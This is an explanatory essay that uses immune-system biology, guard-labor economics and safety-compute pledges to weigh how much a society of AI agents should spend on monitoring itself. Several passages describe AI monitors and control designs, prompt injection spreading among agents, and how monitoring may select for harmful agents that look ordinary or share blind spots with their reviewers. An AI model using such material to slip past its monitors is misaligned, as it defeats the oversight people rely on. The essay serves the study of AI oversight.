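# What share of its resources an AI civilization should spend on overseeing itself

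## The question, and why immune systems bear on it

Internal oversight is the work a society of AI agents does to monitor its own members, investigate whatever the monitoring flags, and stop or correct harmful conduct. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and dealing with other programs, with little human direction. If such agents did most of a society's work, the society would have to spend some of its computing power, energy and time on oversight, leaving less for the work itself. The question is how large the oversight share should be, meaning the fraction of its total resources that the society spends on oversight.

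Spending nothing on oversight is a bad answer because agents act quickly. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, from the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week. Prompt injection (planting text that hijacks an agent's instructions) and reputation manipulation spread faster than the operators could follow.

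A society that put everything into monitoring would have nothing left to protect, and it would be in trouble long before that point. Checks delay honest work, and some of them stop honest work by mistake. So there are three costs to add up: the spending itself, the harm that oversight misses, and the harmless activity that it blocks. Write *x* for the oversight share, *M*(*x*) for losses from misses and *F*(*x*) for losses from false alarms, all as fractions of total resources. The aim is to make

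*x* + *M*(*x*) + *F*(*x*)

as small as possible. *M* falls as spending rises, usually fast at first and then slowly, because the easy cases go first. *F* can move either way: better detectors reduce false alarms, while more checks by the same detectors add to them. The best share lies where one more unit of spending saves exactly one unit of loss. No such society exists yet, so nobody has measured *M* or *F* for one.

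Animals face a version of the same problem. Immune defence uses energy that could go into growth or offspring, and it injures the body when it goes wrong, but animals that put too little energy into it die of infection. Natural selection has shaped this balance for hundreds of millions of years, and biologists have measured parts of it. Their results may not apply to AI agents, because the cells of one body have nearly identical genes and a common interest, while AI agents may differ more from one another and have conflicting interests.

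### How immunity works

The body's first defences are barriers such as skin, mucous membranes and acid. The next is innate immunity, which almost all multicellular organisms have. Its cells carry receptors for features that whole classes of microbes share, such as a molecule in the outer wall of many bacteria. *The interaction of innate immune and adaptive immune system* explains that a small set of receptors covers a wide range of microbes because these features vary so little among them. Innate receptors also respond to molecules that spill out of dying or damaged cells, so innate immunity reacts to signs of damage as well as to microbes.

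Adaptive immunity exists only in vertebrates and relies on two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells. *Targeting TLR/IL-1R Signalling in Human Diseases* describes how each developing cell rearranges stretches of its own DNA to make its receptors, so that the population as a whole carries an enormous variety. A receptor binds a molecule whose shape complements its own, and it also binds similar shapes, some more strongly than others. A cell that finds its match and receives confirming signals multiplies, producing many cells that act against whatever carries that shape. This takes days, so adaptive immunity matters most late in a first infection. Some of the cells survive as memory cells and make the next response faster.

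Random variety in immune receptors lets the body recognise microbes it has never met, but it also produces receptors that fit the body's own molecules. The body destroys or disables many of the cells that carry those receptors, which leaves a gap in its defences that pathogens can exploit by evolving to resemble their host. Raymond Damian named this process molecular mimicry in 1964, borrowing from Henry Walter Bates's nineteenth-century account of palatable butterflies that resemble unpalatable ones; *Visiting Molecular Mimicry Once More* retells the history. A microbe that happens to resemble its host meets fewer cells able to attack it and leaves more descendants, so the resemblance grows over generations without anyone intending it. Wherever harmful AI agents persist and get copied, monitoring would likewise select for those that look ordinary.

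Autoimmunity is immune attack on the body's own healthy tissue, and mimicry can trigger it. *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System* gives the example of mice infected with herpes simplex virus. Part of one viral protein resembles part of a protein in the cornea, so T cells that recognise the virus also attack the eye. Immunopathology is a wider term for any damage an immune response does to the body, including damage done while successfully fighting a real infection. An oversight budget has to allow for both mistaken attacks and collateral damage, since shutting down a harmful agent can also wreck the honest work that depended on it.

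Evolution probably could not have removed autoimmunity without giving up protection. *Potential clinical implications of molecular mimicry-induced autoimmunity* treats some cross-reaction with the body's own molecules as an unavoidable result of recognising so many foreign ones. *Molecular mimicry revisited* suggests, more tentatively, that autoimmunity may be a side effect of better defence, because a more varied set of the molecules that display protein fragments to T cells protects against more pathogens but also makes a mistaken match more likely.

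### Two meanings of tolerance

Self-tolerance is the immune system's learned tendency not to attack the body's own tissue. It comes partly from deleting self-reactive cells in the bone marrow and the thymus (an organ in the chest where T cells mature), and partly from restraining those that escape deletion.

Disease tolerance means limiting the harm an infection does without reducing the number of pathogens. Resistance, its opposite, attacks the pathogens directly. *Disease Tolerance in Toxoplasma Infection* lists tissue repair, antioxidants and shifts in metabolism among the mechanisms of tolerance, and notes that researchers first described it in plants, which have no separate cellular immune system. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* notes that some biologists also count restraining the immune system's own damage to the body as part of disease tolerance.

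In a society of agents, self-tolerance would mean that monitors leave harmless agents alone. Disease tolerance would mean backups, narrow permissions and quick repair, which would limit the damage from a harmful agent even if nobody finds it. But disease tolerance can endanger the rest of a population, because pathogens survive in a tolerant host and can spread from it. *Drosophila melanogaster as a model to study innate immune memory* cites a *Salmonella* strain that spreads more widely because it induces tolerance.

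### Two theories of how much to spend

Life-history theory is the study of how organisms divide limited resources among growth, reproduction and survival. Food used for one purpose is unavailable for the others, so selection favours the division that leaves the most descendants. In 1930 Ronald Fisher asked what circumstances determine how much nourishment a parent should divert from its own body to reproduction. David Lack gave a partial answer for birds in the 1940s, proposing that the best clutch is the one that produces the most surviving young, which may be smaller than the largest clutch the mother could lay. In the 1990s ecologists began to treat immunity as another use of the same limited resources, which implies that the best level of defence is usually lower than the most protective one.

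Doyle McKey, in 1974, and David Rhoades, in 1979, first developed optimal defence theory to explain why poisons are unevenly spread through a plant's tissues. Making poison takes resources, so a plant does best to concentrate it in parts that are valuable and likely to be attacked, such as young leaves and seeds. The wider theory of how much defence is worthwhile includes the same factors (the value at stake, the chance of attack and the resources protection requires) and adds timing. Constitutive defence runs whether or not a threat is present, while inducible defence builds up only after the organism detects one. The theory implies that an AI civilization should not monitor all its agents at the same rate, because an agent that can switch off a power station warrants more monitoring than one that formats documents.

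### Base rate, sensitivity and specificity

The size of a budget also depends on how often the detectors err, which is determined by three quantities. The base rate is the fraction of all cases that are harmful. Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful cases that the detector catches. Specificity is the fraction of harmless cases that it does not flag, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

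Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 9 | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Harmless tasks | about 100 (false alarms) | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The monitor flags about 109 tasks, of which only 9, or 8%, are harmful. It is quite accurate, but harmless tasks are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of harmful tasks it catches. If 10% of tasks were harmful, the same monitor would flag 900 harmful tasks and 90 harmless ones, and 91% of its flags would be right.

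An operator can always raise a detector's sensitivity by flagging cases on weaker evidence, but this lowers its specificity. Catching more harmful cases at the same false-alarm rate requires better discrimination (γ), a measure of how well the detector separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Staged monitoring is one way to improve discrimination with limited resources. It runs a simple check on every case and more resource-intensive checks only on the cases that the simple check flags.

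### From computer immune systems to AI ones

Stephanie Forrest and colleagues pioneered the analogy between computer security and immunity in the 1990s, as *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. Their negative-selection method, modeled on the thymus, generates detectors at random, discards any that match the system's normal activity, and uses the rest to watch for abnormal activity.

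In *Computer Immunology*, Burgess (1998) doubted that computers should copy the immune system's distinction between self and non-self, because an administrator can learn little about whether a program is safe from where it came from. Burgess preferred the danger model, a controversial theory in which immune responses begin with signs of damage. In a computer, such a sign might be a program that crashes instead of exiting normally. Burgess also drew a lesson about resource use from the body, which keeps a few cells making random spot checks and clones many more only after one of them finds something.

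Random checking requires many checks, though, and Burgess estimated how many. If one check recognises a fraction *f* of all dangerous patterns, the probability that *n* independent checks all miss a given threat is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*nf*). If *f* is 0.001, an even chance of detection requires about 700 checks on each suspicious object. (Burgess prints 7,000, apparently an arithmetical slip.) A body with some 10¹² lymphocytes can do that many. Burgess concluded that computers could not, and would have to compensate by making each check more intelligent. The paper discusses overhead several times but does not propose how much of a machine's capacity should go to defence.

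The field continued under the name artificial immune systems. In *libtissue*, Twycross and Aickelin (2010) built software in which artificial cells respond to signals inside simulated tissue, and used it to detect intruders on computers. By 2025 the idea had reached AI policy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) called for AI models built to spot and contain threats, and criticized AI companies for still investing mostly in the capabilities of general-purpose models.

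Several groups have since proposed immune systems for AI agents themselves. The most ambitious proposal, ALIGN's *AI Immune System (AIS)*, covers a whole society of agents. ALIGN argues that human overseers are too slow, so AI systems should monitor one another. Lightweight sensors would watch every agent's behaviour and use of resources. Local guardians would isolate or slow down suspects, regional hubs would settle harder cases by a rapid vote among monitors, and a global layer would pool what the others learn. The full sequence is meant to take 15 to 30 seconds. On resources, ALIGN asks only that monitors keep a "sustained resource advantage", and gives no figure. The share this requires depends on what the advantage is measured against. An advantage over each suspect agent could take few resources, whereas an advantage over all the watched agents together would put the oversight share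 above one half.

Shen and colleagues place the defence inside each agent's own reasoning loop. Their design has six layers, from secure hardware up to a network through which agents share "vaccines", meaning rules or small adjustments to a model that block a known attack. Before release, each vaccine goes through a simulated thymus, which tests it on harmless behaviour. A vaccine fails if its "Autoimmunity Rate", the fraction of harmless actions it blocks, exceeds a threshold that they say is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. This threshold limits false alarms but does not determine how much to spend on defence. It also does not account for the base rate of harmful tasks. In the example above, a rate of 0.05 would block about 500 harmless tasks to stop at most 10 harmful ones. Shen and colleagues concede that formal methods for choosing the threshold are underdeveloped. They also list computational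 overhead as a limitation but have not measured it.

*AgentAntibody* (2026) is narrower and includes experiments. It defends agents against prompt injection by storing a reusable "antibody" after an attack. In tests that began with an empty library, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after eighty, with an average of only 2.44 antibodies stored. The paper reports the resources used to run the defence but not those used to run the agents, so the defence's share of the total can't be calculated.

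In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) matches parts of the cell to parts of agent software. Innate immunity corresponds to fast filters for known attack phrases. Adaptive immunity corresponds to a label on every message recording where it came from, and a gate that stops messages from untrusted channels from triggering risky actions. Banu uses "autoimmunity" to mean that one agent invents a fact and others build on it. This is misplaced trust, which is closer to a missed threat than to the false alarm of biological autoimmunity.

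The budget Banu writes about limits an agent's whole run. If every step uses at least *c* and the agent starts with *R*, it can take at most *R*/*c* steps. Banu states that how to split the work between filters that use few resources and layers that use more "is not estimated here".

A second result of Banu's deals more directly with how much oversight reduces errors. Suppose an agent errs with probability *p* and a reviewer misses an error with the same probability. If the two fail independently, an error gets through with probability *p*². If their failures have correlation *ρ*, the probability is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 10%, 1% of actions are errors that get through independent review, and a correlation of 0.5 raises that to 5.5%. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots therefore adds much less safety than a different kind of check that uses the same resources.

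None of these proposals sets a share for oversight or gives a method for finding one. Some individual monitors have known costs. For example, *AgentBouncer* (2026), which vets coding agents' system calls, adds 38% to the cost of a run and 79% to its duration.

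## What counts as oversight spending

The size of the oversight share depends on which activities go into it. A ledger with five lines keeps the costs apart.

| Line | What it includes | In the oversight share? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checks that always run, on every agent or on a sample | Yes |
| Investigation | Closer study of whatever monitoring flags | Yes |
| Enforcement | Stopping or correcting harmful agents, and restoring honest work that a shutdown interrupted | Yes |
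| Blocked work | Harmless work that false alarms stop or delay | No |
| Undetected harm | Damage from misses | No |

Monitoring, investigation and enforcement together make up *x*, the oversight share. Losses from blocked work are *F*, and losses from undetected harm are *M*. The society wants to minimize the sum of all five, so a low oversight share is not good in itself. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of resources spends 30 on monitoring, 8 on investigation and 2 on enforcement, and loses 10 to blocked work and 50 to undetected harm. Its oversight share is 4%, and the sum is 10% of its resources. If doubling the monitoring cut undetected harm to 10 and changed nothing else, the oversight share would rise to 7% but the sum would fall to 9%.

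Each cost should appear only once. When a false alarm leads investigators to check and clear a harmless agent, their effort counts as investigation, and only the agent's lost working time counts as blocked work. False alarms can still use up most of the investigation budget. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 109 flagged tasks were harmless, so if every investigation took the same effort, over 90% of the effort would go to harmless tasks.

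The percentage also depends on the denominator. Engineers usually quote an overhead, which is the extra resources as a percentage of the work itself, whereas the oversight share is a percentage of work and oversight combined. An overhead of *h* is therefore a share of *h*/(1 + *h*). The 20% compute overhead reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) would be a share of 16.7%, and AgentBouncer's 38% would be 27.5%. Biologists have a similar choice, since they can measure the energy an animal uses for immunity against its resting energy use or against the energy in everything it eats.

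Some activities are hard to classify because they check for harm and do other useful work at the same time. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev 2004) gives an example from American trucking. In the 1980s, companies installed trip recorders, which logged a truck's speed and idle time but gave the company the data only after the trip. The recorders didn't help dispatchers coordinate with drivers, so their only function was control, and drivers who had them drove more slowly. They count entirely as monitoring, while other on-board computers, which also improved coordination, count only in part. One reasonable rule is to count only the resources a society could save if it knew all its agents were harmless. Under this rule, an agent that reviews code for ordinary bugs adds nothing to the oversight share until it also looks for sabotage.

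### Training as a substitute

Training agents to behave well does not count as oversight spending, because it shapes their tendencies before they start work. Retraining an agent after it has done harm does count, as enforcement, because it is a correction. Backups and narrow permissions do not count, because they limit the damage from harmful behavior, as disease tolerance limits the damage from an infection.

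Training and oversight are substitutes in the economic sense, because the more a society has of one, the less it gains from adding the other. If better training halved the number of harmful tasks in the earlier example, the monitor would catch 4 or 5 instead of 9, while using the same resources and flagging just as many harmless tasks. A monitor that was barely worth running before would no longer be worth running.

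Bowles and Jayadev make a similar point about people. A society can get its members to follow rules through coercion, social pressure, internalized norms or shared expectations, and some of these take far more resources than others. Drivers keep to one side of the road with little enforcement, and in some countries most people pay their taxes voluntarily. Training may have a further advantage for AI because a developer trains a model once and every copy benefits, whereas monitoring uses resources on every task. But training can fail, and some monitoring is needed to detect when it does.

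The five-line total treats the amount of training as fixed. A society deciding how much to put into both training and oversight would add training to the total, and would move resources between the two until the last unit did equal good in either. Two societies that face the same dangers could then correctly choose quite different oversight shares.

### Guard labor

Bowles and Jayadev tried to measure guard labor, which they define as effort that enforces claims to property and obligations instead of producing things. They count supervisors, private security guards, police, court and prison staff, soldiers, civilian defence employees and workers who make military equipment. They also count prisoners and the unemployed, because in their model the threats of prison and of losing a job help make people comply. By this count, guard labor made up about 26% of the United States labor force in 2002.

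Most of these people are not guards in the everyday sense. Supervisors made up 15.7% of the labor force, while police, security guards, and court and prison staff together made up about 2.2%. CEPR, an economic policy think tank, puts the number of security guards at more than 850,000 in 2022, which is roughly 0.5% of the American labor force.

| Who or what counts | Size in the United States |
|---|---|
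| Security guards only | about 0.5% of the labor force (2022) |
| Police, security guards, court and prison staff | about 2.2% of the labor force (2002) |
| The same, plus the military and supervisors | about 19% of the labor force (2002) |
| The same, plus prisoners and the unemployed | about 26% of the labor force (2002) |
| All "transaction processing" (Douglass North's estimate) | about half of output |

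The last row comes from a criticism of guard labor. Econlib (2007), an economics website, called it misleading to describe guard labor as police, guards, soldiers "and others" when supervisors are the largest group. It contrasted the idea with the work of the economic historian Douglass North, who estimated that about half of American output consists of processing transactions. North thought supervisors and similar workers add value because they make property rights work and so allow more efficient production. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, owners use supervision to extract effort from workers. Bowles and Jayadev concede that real foremen also solve technical problems and coordinate work, which their definition counts as productive.

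Even the number of supervisors depends on how supervision is defined. In a 1980 survey that Bowles and Jayadev cite, 19.7% of American workers said they directed the tasks of more than one subordinate, 15.4% said they could affect subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal, and 10.6% said both. Systems of AI agents raise the same difficulty, because a coordinating agent often assigns tasks to other agents and then checks their results. Counting all of that agent's computing as oversight could make the oversight share several times larger without adding any protection.

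In 2014 Bowles and Jayadev published a narrower count in a newspaper article. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the count starts with "protective service workers" and reaches 5.2 million people with soldiers and weapons makers added. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people* pointed out that protective service workers include firefighters and animal-control officers, and that only about a third are private security guards.

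In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) return to a broad definition of guard labor as occupations devoted to getting effort out of other workers. By their measure, it rose from 19.5% of the American labor force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Their definition differs from Bowles and Jayadev's, so the trend is more informative than a comparison of the two studies' levels.

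### Why a high share may be a symptom

More unequal societies tend to have more guard labor. Bowles and Jayadev found that guard labor in rich countries ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States, not counting police and private guards, for whom they lacked data. Their 2004 paper reported a correlation of 0.91 between guard labor and income inequality, based on only eight countries. Their 2007 article gives 0.40, which is the safer figure. Within the United States, Petach and Wilson found more guard labor in local labor markets where household incomes were more unequal, and less where more workers belonged to unions.

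The countries with the most guards are not necessarily a good model for other societies. Where there is more conflict, each additional guard prevents more harm, so the best share of resources to spend on protection is higher. But a society with more conflict is still worse off than a peaceful one, because it spends more on protection and probably suffers more harm too. Similarly, a high oversight share among AI agents could be a sign that their training had failed or that their goals conflicted.

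A society with a high share may also be spending too much, for a reason Bowles and Jayadev explain. An employer can get more effort out of workers by hiring supervisors, or by paying well enough that workers fear losing their jobs. Both cost the employer money, but for society the extra pay only moves resources from one person to another, while supervision uses up the supervisor's time. Employers ignore this difference, so together they buy more supervision than is efficient. Companies that each chose how closely to monitor their own AI agents might overspend for a similar reason if the agents responded to rewards, although nobody has shown that they would respond as workers do.

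The historical record also doesn't show how much guarding is best. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, the 2014 article found that the share of guard labor had risen fivefold since 1890, when the homicide rate was much higher. The extra guards may have helped reduce killing, or both changes may have had other causes. Part of the rise may only reflect specialization. Neighbours and relatives once did much of the punishing of rule-breakers, through gossip, shunning and sometimes violence, and a count of occupations doesn't include that effort. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that informal policing may also explain part of Switzerland's low figure.

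Phenomenal World's *GUARD LABOR* points to work by Vincent Geloso and Vadim Kufenko, who ask whether prohibition, which creates illegal markets for the police to suppress, explains guard labor better than inequality does. Bowles and Jayadev themselves say that their correlations between inequality and guard labor do not identify causes.

### The cost of watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of a surveillance system that nobody has built. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a new technology that would make it easy for one person to destroy a city. Bostrom argues that a state might then need to intercept almost anyone who started preparing to use it, and describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs would classify the wearer's activities in real time and pass suspicious footage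 to human officers, who could question the wearer or send police.

Bostrom writes that this system could watch the whole world for less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumption about how far the prices of cameras, data and computing might fall. For 7.7 billion people, the total is nearly $1.1 trillion a year, which was about 0.8% of world output in 2019 after adjusting for price differences between countries, or about 1.2% at market exchange rates. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, and with it the need for police, courts and prisons.

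This estimate covers only spending, so it leaves out blocked work and undetected harm. Bostrom discusses such losses. People under constant observation might become more guarded and conventional, and a despot could take over the system. He also imagines that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that policy would imprison 0.01% of the population. This would be a grave injustice, but it would reduce output so little that an estimate of resources alone would barely reflect it.

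Bostrom's 1% is probably too low for AI agents. World output per person was about $11,000 in 2019, so $140 of surveillance was small by comparison. An AI monitor runs on the same kind of hardware as the agent it watches, and it may have to read everything the agent writes. How much it costs relative to the agent depends on how much smaller or more selective it can be.

### Shares for safety research

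AI companies and their critics have proposed percentages of their own, but mostly for safety research, which includes designing better monitors. That research produces knowledge that can keep reducing risk after the spending stops. Oversight includes running the monitors, and it has to continue for as long as the agents work.

OpenAI made the best-known pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company promised to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had spent 5% of that amount each year while its total compute doubled annually, the research would have received about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year.

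*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

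Also in 2023, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The call was not binding. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. That is far below a third, although it covers one week of computing rather than a year's budget.

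Newer proposals tie the share to how capable AI has become. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often takes at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. This is weak support for a share of compute, because capital cost excludes running costs and because reactors and AI systems fail in different ways.

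*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where additional compute for safety research should come from. In its model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later risk. If developing AI at full speed would have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general reason to do safety research early is that knowledge gained sooner has longer to reduce risk. This reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because the resources it needs rise and fall with the amount of work that agents do.

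## What defence costs an animal

Biologists have measured parts of what animals spend on immunity, but not the share of its lifetime energy that any animal uses for it. Immune cells make up about 1.6% of a man's weight. Fighting an infection usually raises the energy an animal uses at rest by between 5% and 30% for as long as the response lasts. These figures cannot be combined into one percentage because the first is a share of weight and the second is an increase over a baseline that already includes some immune spending. How often an animal has to fight infection also depends on where it lives.

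### The immune system by weight

In *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells*, Sender, Weiss and colleagues (2023) estimated how many immune cells a healthy 73 kg man has. They multiplied published cell counts per gram of tissue by the weight of each organ, and added newer imaging data for the spleen, lymph nodes and thymus. The total was 1.8 trillion cells weighing 1.2 kg, or about 1.6% of body weight. The 95% confidence interval for the weight is 0.8 to 1.9 kg, or 1.1% to 2.6% of body weight. They estimated about 1 kg (1.7%) for a 60 kg woman and about 600 g (1.9%) for a 32 kg child. The three shares are close partly because the researchers assumed that each organ has the same density of immune cells in everyone.

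Macrophages, large cells that swallow microbes and debris, are 10% of immune cells by number but about half by weight. Lymphocytes, mostly B and T cells, are 40% by number and 15% by weight. Nearly 80% of all immune cells are in the bone marrow and the lymphatic system, and about 2% are in the blood, where researchers most often sample them.

A tissue's weight is a poor guide to how much energy it uses. The brain is about as heavy as the immune system, yet it uses roughly a fifth of a resting adult's energy, while body fat weighs many times more and uses far less. An immune cell's energy use also depends on what it is doing. A neutrophil (a short-lived cell that attacks microbes) needs little energy while it waits in the marrow, but a lymphocyte multiplying against an infection has to build a whole new cell at each division. Turnover matters too. If two animals have equally heavy immune systems,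 the one that replaces its cells twice as fast uses more energy. Similarly, the number of monitors in an AI society would be a poor measure of its oversight share without knowing how much computing each one does.

It is also unclear what the 1.2 kg should include. It leaves out antibodies, skin and the defensive proteins that the liver makes, but includes macrophages whose main work is clearing away dead cells and recycling iron, which a body would need even without microbes. Under the rule suggested for oversight spending, that work would not count. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) counts only responses to actual threats as defence, and treats the routine upkeep of immune tissue as general maintenance of the body. The oversight share is defined more broadly, since it includes constant monitoring.

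### Building, maintaining and using defences

In *Trade-offs between acquired and innate immune defenses in humans*, McDade, Georgiev and Kuzawa (2016) separate the resources needed to develop an immune system from those needed to maintain and activate it, and from the damage it does. They adapt their ranking of innate and acquired immunity from an earlier one by Klasing.

| | Innate immunity | Adaptive immunity |
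|---|---|---|
| Development | low | very high |
| Maintenance | medium | low |
| Activation | high | low |
| Damage to the body | medium | low |
| Protection against a new threat | good | poor |
| Protection against a threat met before | good | excellent |

The entries are judgements about relative size, not measurements. Adaptive immunity ranks high on development because the thymus destroys over 95% of T cells as they develop, so the body makes at least twenty for each one it releases. Development also takes time. A child's adaptive immunity has to be exposed to the local microbes before it works well against them, and the child is more vulnerable until then.

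Maintenance is the hardest stage to measure, because it requires comparing an animal with a similar one that has no immune system to maintain. *Immunocompetence as a Component of Energy Budgets* describes one attempt. Researchers gave white-footed mice either saline or cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses immunity, every other day and tracked their energy use. According to *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, Derting and Compton concluded from work on this species that maintaining the immune system takes very little energy. Cyclophosphamide also harms other dividing cells, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing immunity.

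Råberg, Vestberg and colleagues found that mice genetically engineered to lack lymphocytes, and therefore adaptive immunity, used more energy at rest than normal mice. They conclude that having both innate and adaptive immunity saves energy, presumably because innate immunity has to work harder alone. If so, removing one layer of defence can increase the total resources that defence uses. The same might happen in an AI society that dropped its specialised detectors and relied on crude filters that set off many investigations.

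Activation is easier to measure because researchers can compare the same animal before and after. Fever alone raises energy use by 7–15% per degree Celsius, depending on the species, and by about 13% per degree in humans. The table lists measurements from McDade and colleagues, the resource-allocation review, and *Immune-Challenged Fish Up-Regulate Their Metabolic Scope to Support Locomotion* (Bonneaud, Wilson and Seebacher, 2016). Most of the experiments provoked an immune response with harmless material because living microbes could have caused damage of their own.

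| Animal | Trigger | Rise in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | mild respiratory infection | 8% |
| Human adults | endotoxin, a bacterial product | about 20% on average, up to 40% |
| House sparrows | a plant protein that stimulates T cells | 29% |
| Great tits | sheep red blood cells | nearly 9% |
| Marsh tit nestlings | fleas | 17% |
| Tuco-tucos (burrowing rodents) | sheep red blood cells | 20–35% |
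| Rainbow trout | vaccine | about 20% |
| Cabbage butterfly pupae | nylon implant | nearly 8% |

Most of these figures are percentages of resting energy use, and they are smaller as percentages of all the energy an animal uses in a day. For the tuco-tucos, a rise of 20–35% came to about 15% of daily energy use.

These increases in energy use shrink further when averaged over a year. If a response raises energy use by a fraction *a*, and the animal is responding for a fraction *t* of the time, the yearly average rises by *at*. If a man has mild respiratory infections for three weeks a year, and they raise his energy use by 8%, his yearly average rises by 0.08 × 21/365, or less than half a percent. An animal with a lasting infection would have the full increase all year.

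Responses that draw on immune memory use much less. McDade and colleagues studied infants who received a second dose of a meningitis vaccine more than seven months after the first. The second response produced 15.5 mg more antibody than the first. A marginally nourished 10 kg infant makes about 35 g of protein a day, so the extra antibody was about 0.04% of one day's production. This figure leaves out some of what the response used, such as the energy for signalling between cells, but those omissions would have to be very large to make the response a substantial demand on the infant.

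The last stage is collateral damage. Immune responses often release chemicals that are toxic to the animal's own cells (Moret 2003). This damage does not show up in energy measurements until the body starts repairing it, and even then researchers struggle to separate the energy and protein used for repair from those used for ordinary upkeep. Some of the damage lasts, as in autoimmune disease.

### Shuar children

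The best evidence on how much energy the body uses to cope with constant exposure to infection comes from the Shuar, an indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting, fishing and growing food. *Constraint and trade-offs regulate energy expenditure during childhood* (Urlacher, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2019) compared 44 Shuar children aged 5 to 12 with 40 children from the United States and Northern Ireland. After adjusting for age, sex and body composition, the Shuar children used 213 more kilocalories a day at rest (20% more), but their total energy use was about the same.

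If immunity accounted for all of the extra 213 kilocalories, it would use about 12% of a Shuar child's total energy, on top of whatever the other children use for immunity. None of the Shuar children was seriously ill during the study. Shuar children with more antibody in their blood also used more energy at rest, which supports the immune explanation without relying on a comparison between countries. The tropical climate is an unlikely cause, since people in warm places need less energy to stay warm.

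Still, 12% is best read as an upper estimate of the difference. Researchers measured resting energy use early in the morning and scaled it up to a whole day. Urlacher and colleagues suggest that resting energy use may vary less over the day in the Shuar, in which case scaling up from the morning exaggerates the gap. The two groups also differed in diet. *A causal model of human growth and its estimation* estimates that Matsigenka children, who also live in the Amazon, have higher metabolic rates than American children, and suggests that their diet in their first years may be part of the reason.

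The unchanged total fits the constrained theory of energy use, which holds that the human body keeps its total within a narrow range. Using more energy for immunity would then leave less for other things, even when food is available. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* contrasts this theory with the older additive one, in which each new activity adds to the total. The Shuar children were about 7.6 cm shorter than the others for their age and sex. *Evidence for height and immune function trade-offs among preadolescents* reports that among 344 children up to the age of eight in the Bolivian Amazon, those with higher markers of adaptive immunity tended to be shorter for their age. Neither study can rule out that repeated illness stunted the children directly, for instance by reducing their appetite.

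### What animals give up

Experiments can separate the immune response from the illness. Moret and Schmid-Hempel (2000), in *Survival for Immunity*, gave bumblebee workers either lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the surface of bacteria, or sterile latex beads about the size of bacteria. Both set off an immune response, but neither can infect a bee. The researchers then stopped feeding 300 workers from nine colonies and recorded how long each lived. Control bees, given only a salt solution, lived for 20.8 hours on average. At any given moment, bees given beads were 1.56 times as likely to die as the controls, and bees given lipopolysaccharide about 1.75 times as likely. The risk was higher still for bees given both.

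The abstract gives the effect as survival reduced "by 50 to 70%". These figures are ratios of the risk of dying, not reductions in how long the bees lived. In a separate test with unlimited sugar water, over 90% of bees survived for three days whatever they had received, even at ten times the dose of lipopolysaccharide or a hundred times the dose of beads. Poisoning is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the immune response was dangerous only to bees that could not eat more to compensate.

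In 1997, Gregory Demas and colleagues directly measured the energy used in an immune response. They immunised adult mice with a protein from the keyhole limpet, a sea snail, and gave control mice saline. The immunised mice used more oxygen, and published summaries report increases of 15–30% for this and similarly mild immune challenges. The protein activates the immune system only weakly, so the researchers expected real infections to use far more energy.

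Bonneaud and colleagues found that immune challenges reduced growth in mosquitofish. Ten females that received lipopolysaccharide lost about 4% of their weight in a week, while ten controls gained 8%. Nine others received sheep red blood cells and gained only 5%, although their resting metabolism on the seventh day was no higher than the controls'. Measuring oxygen use alone would have missed this slower growth, although the researchers did not measure this group's oxygen use earlier in the week.

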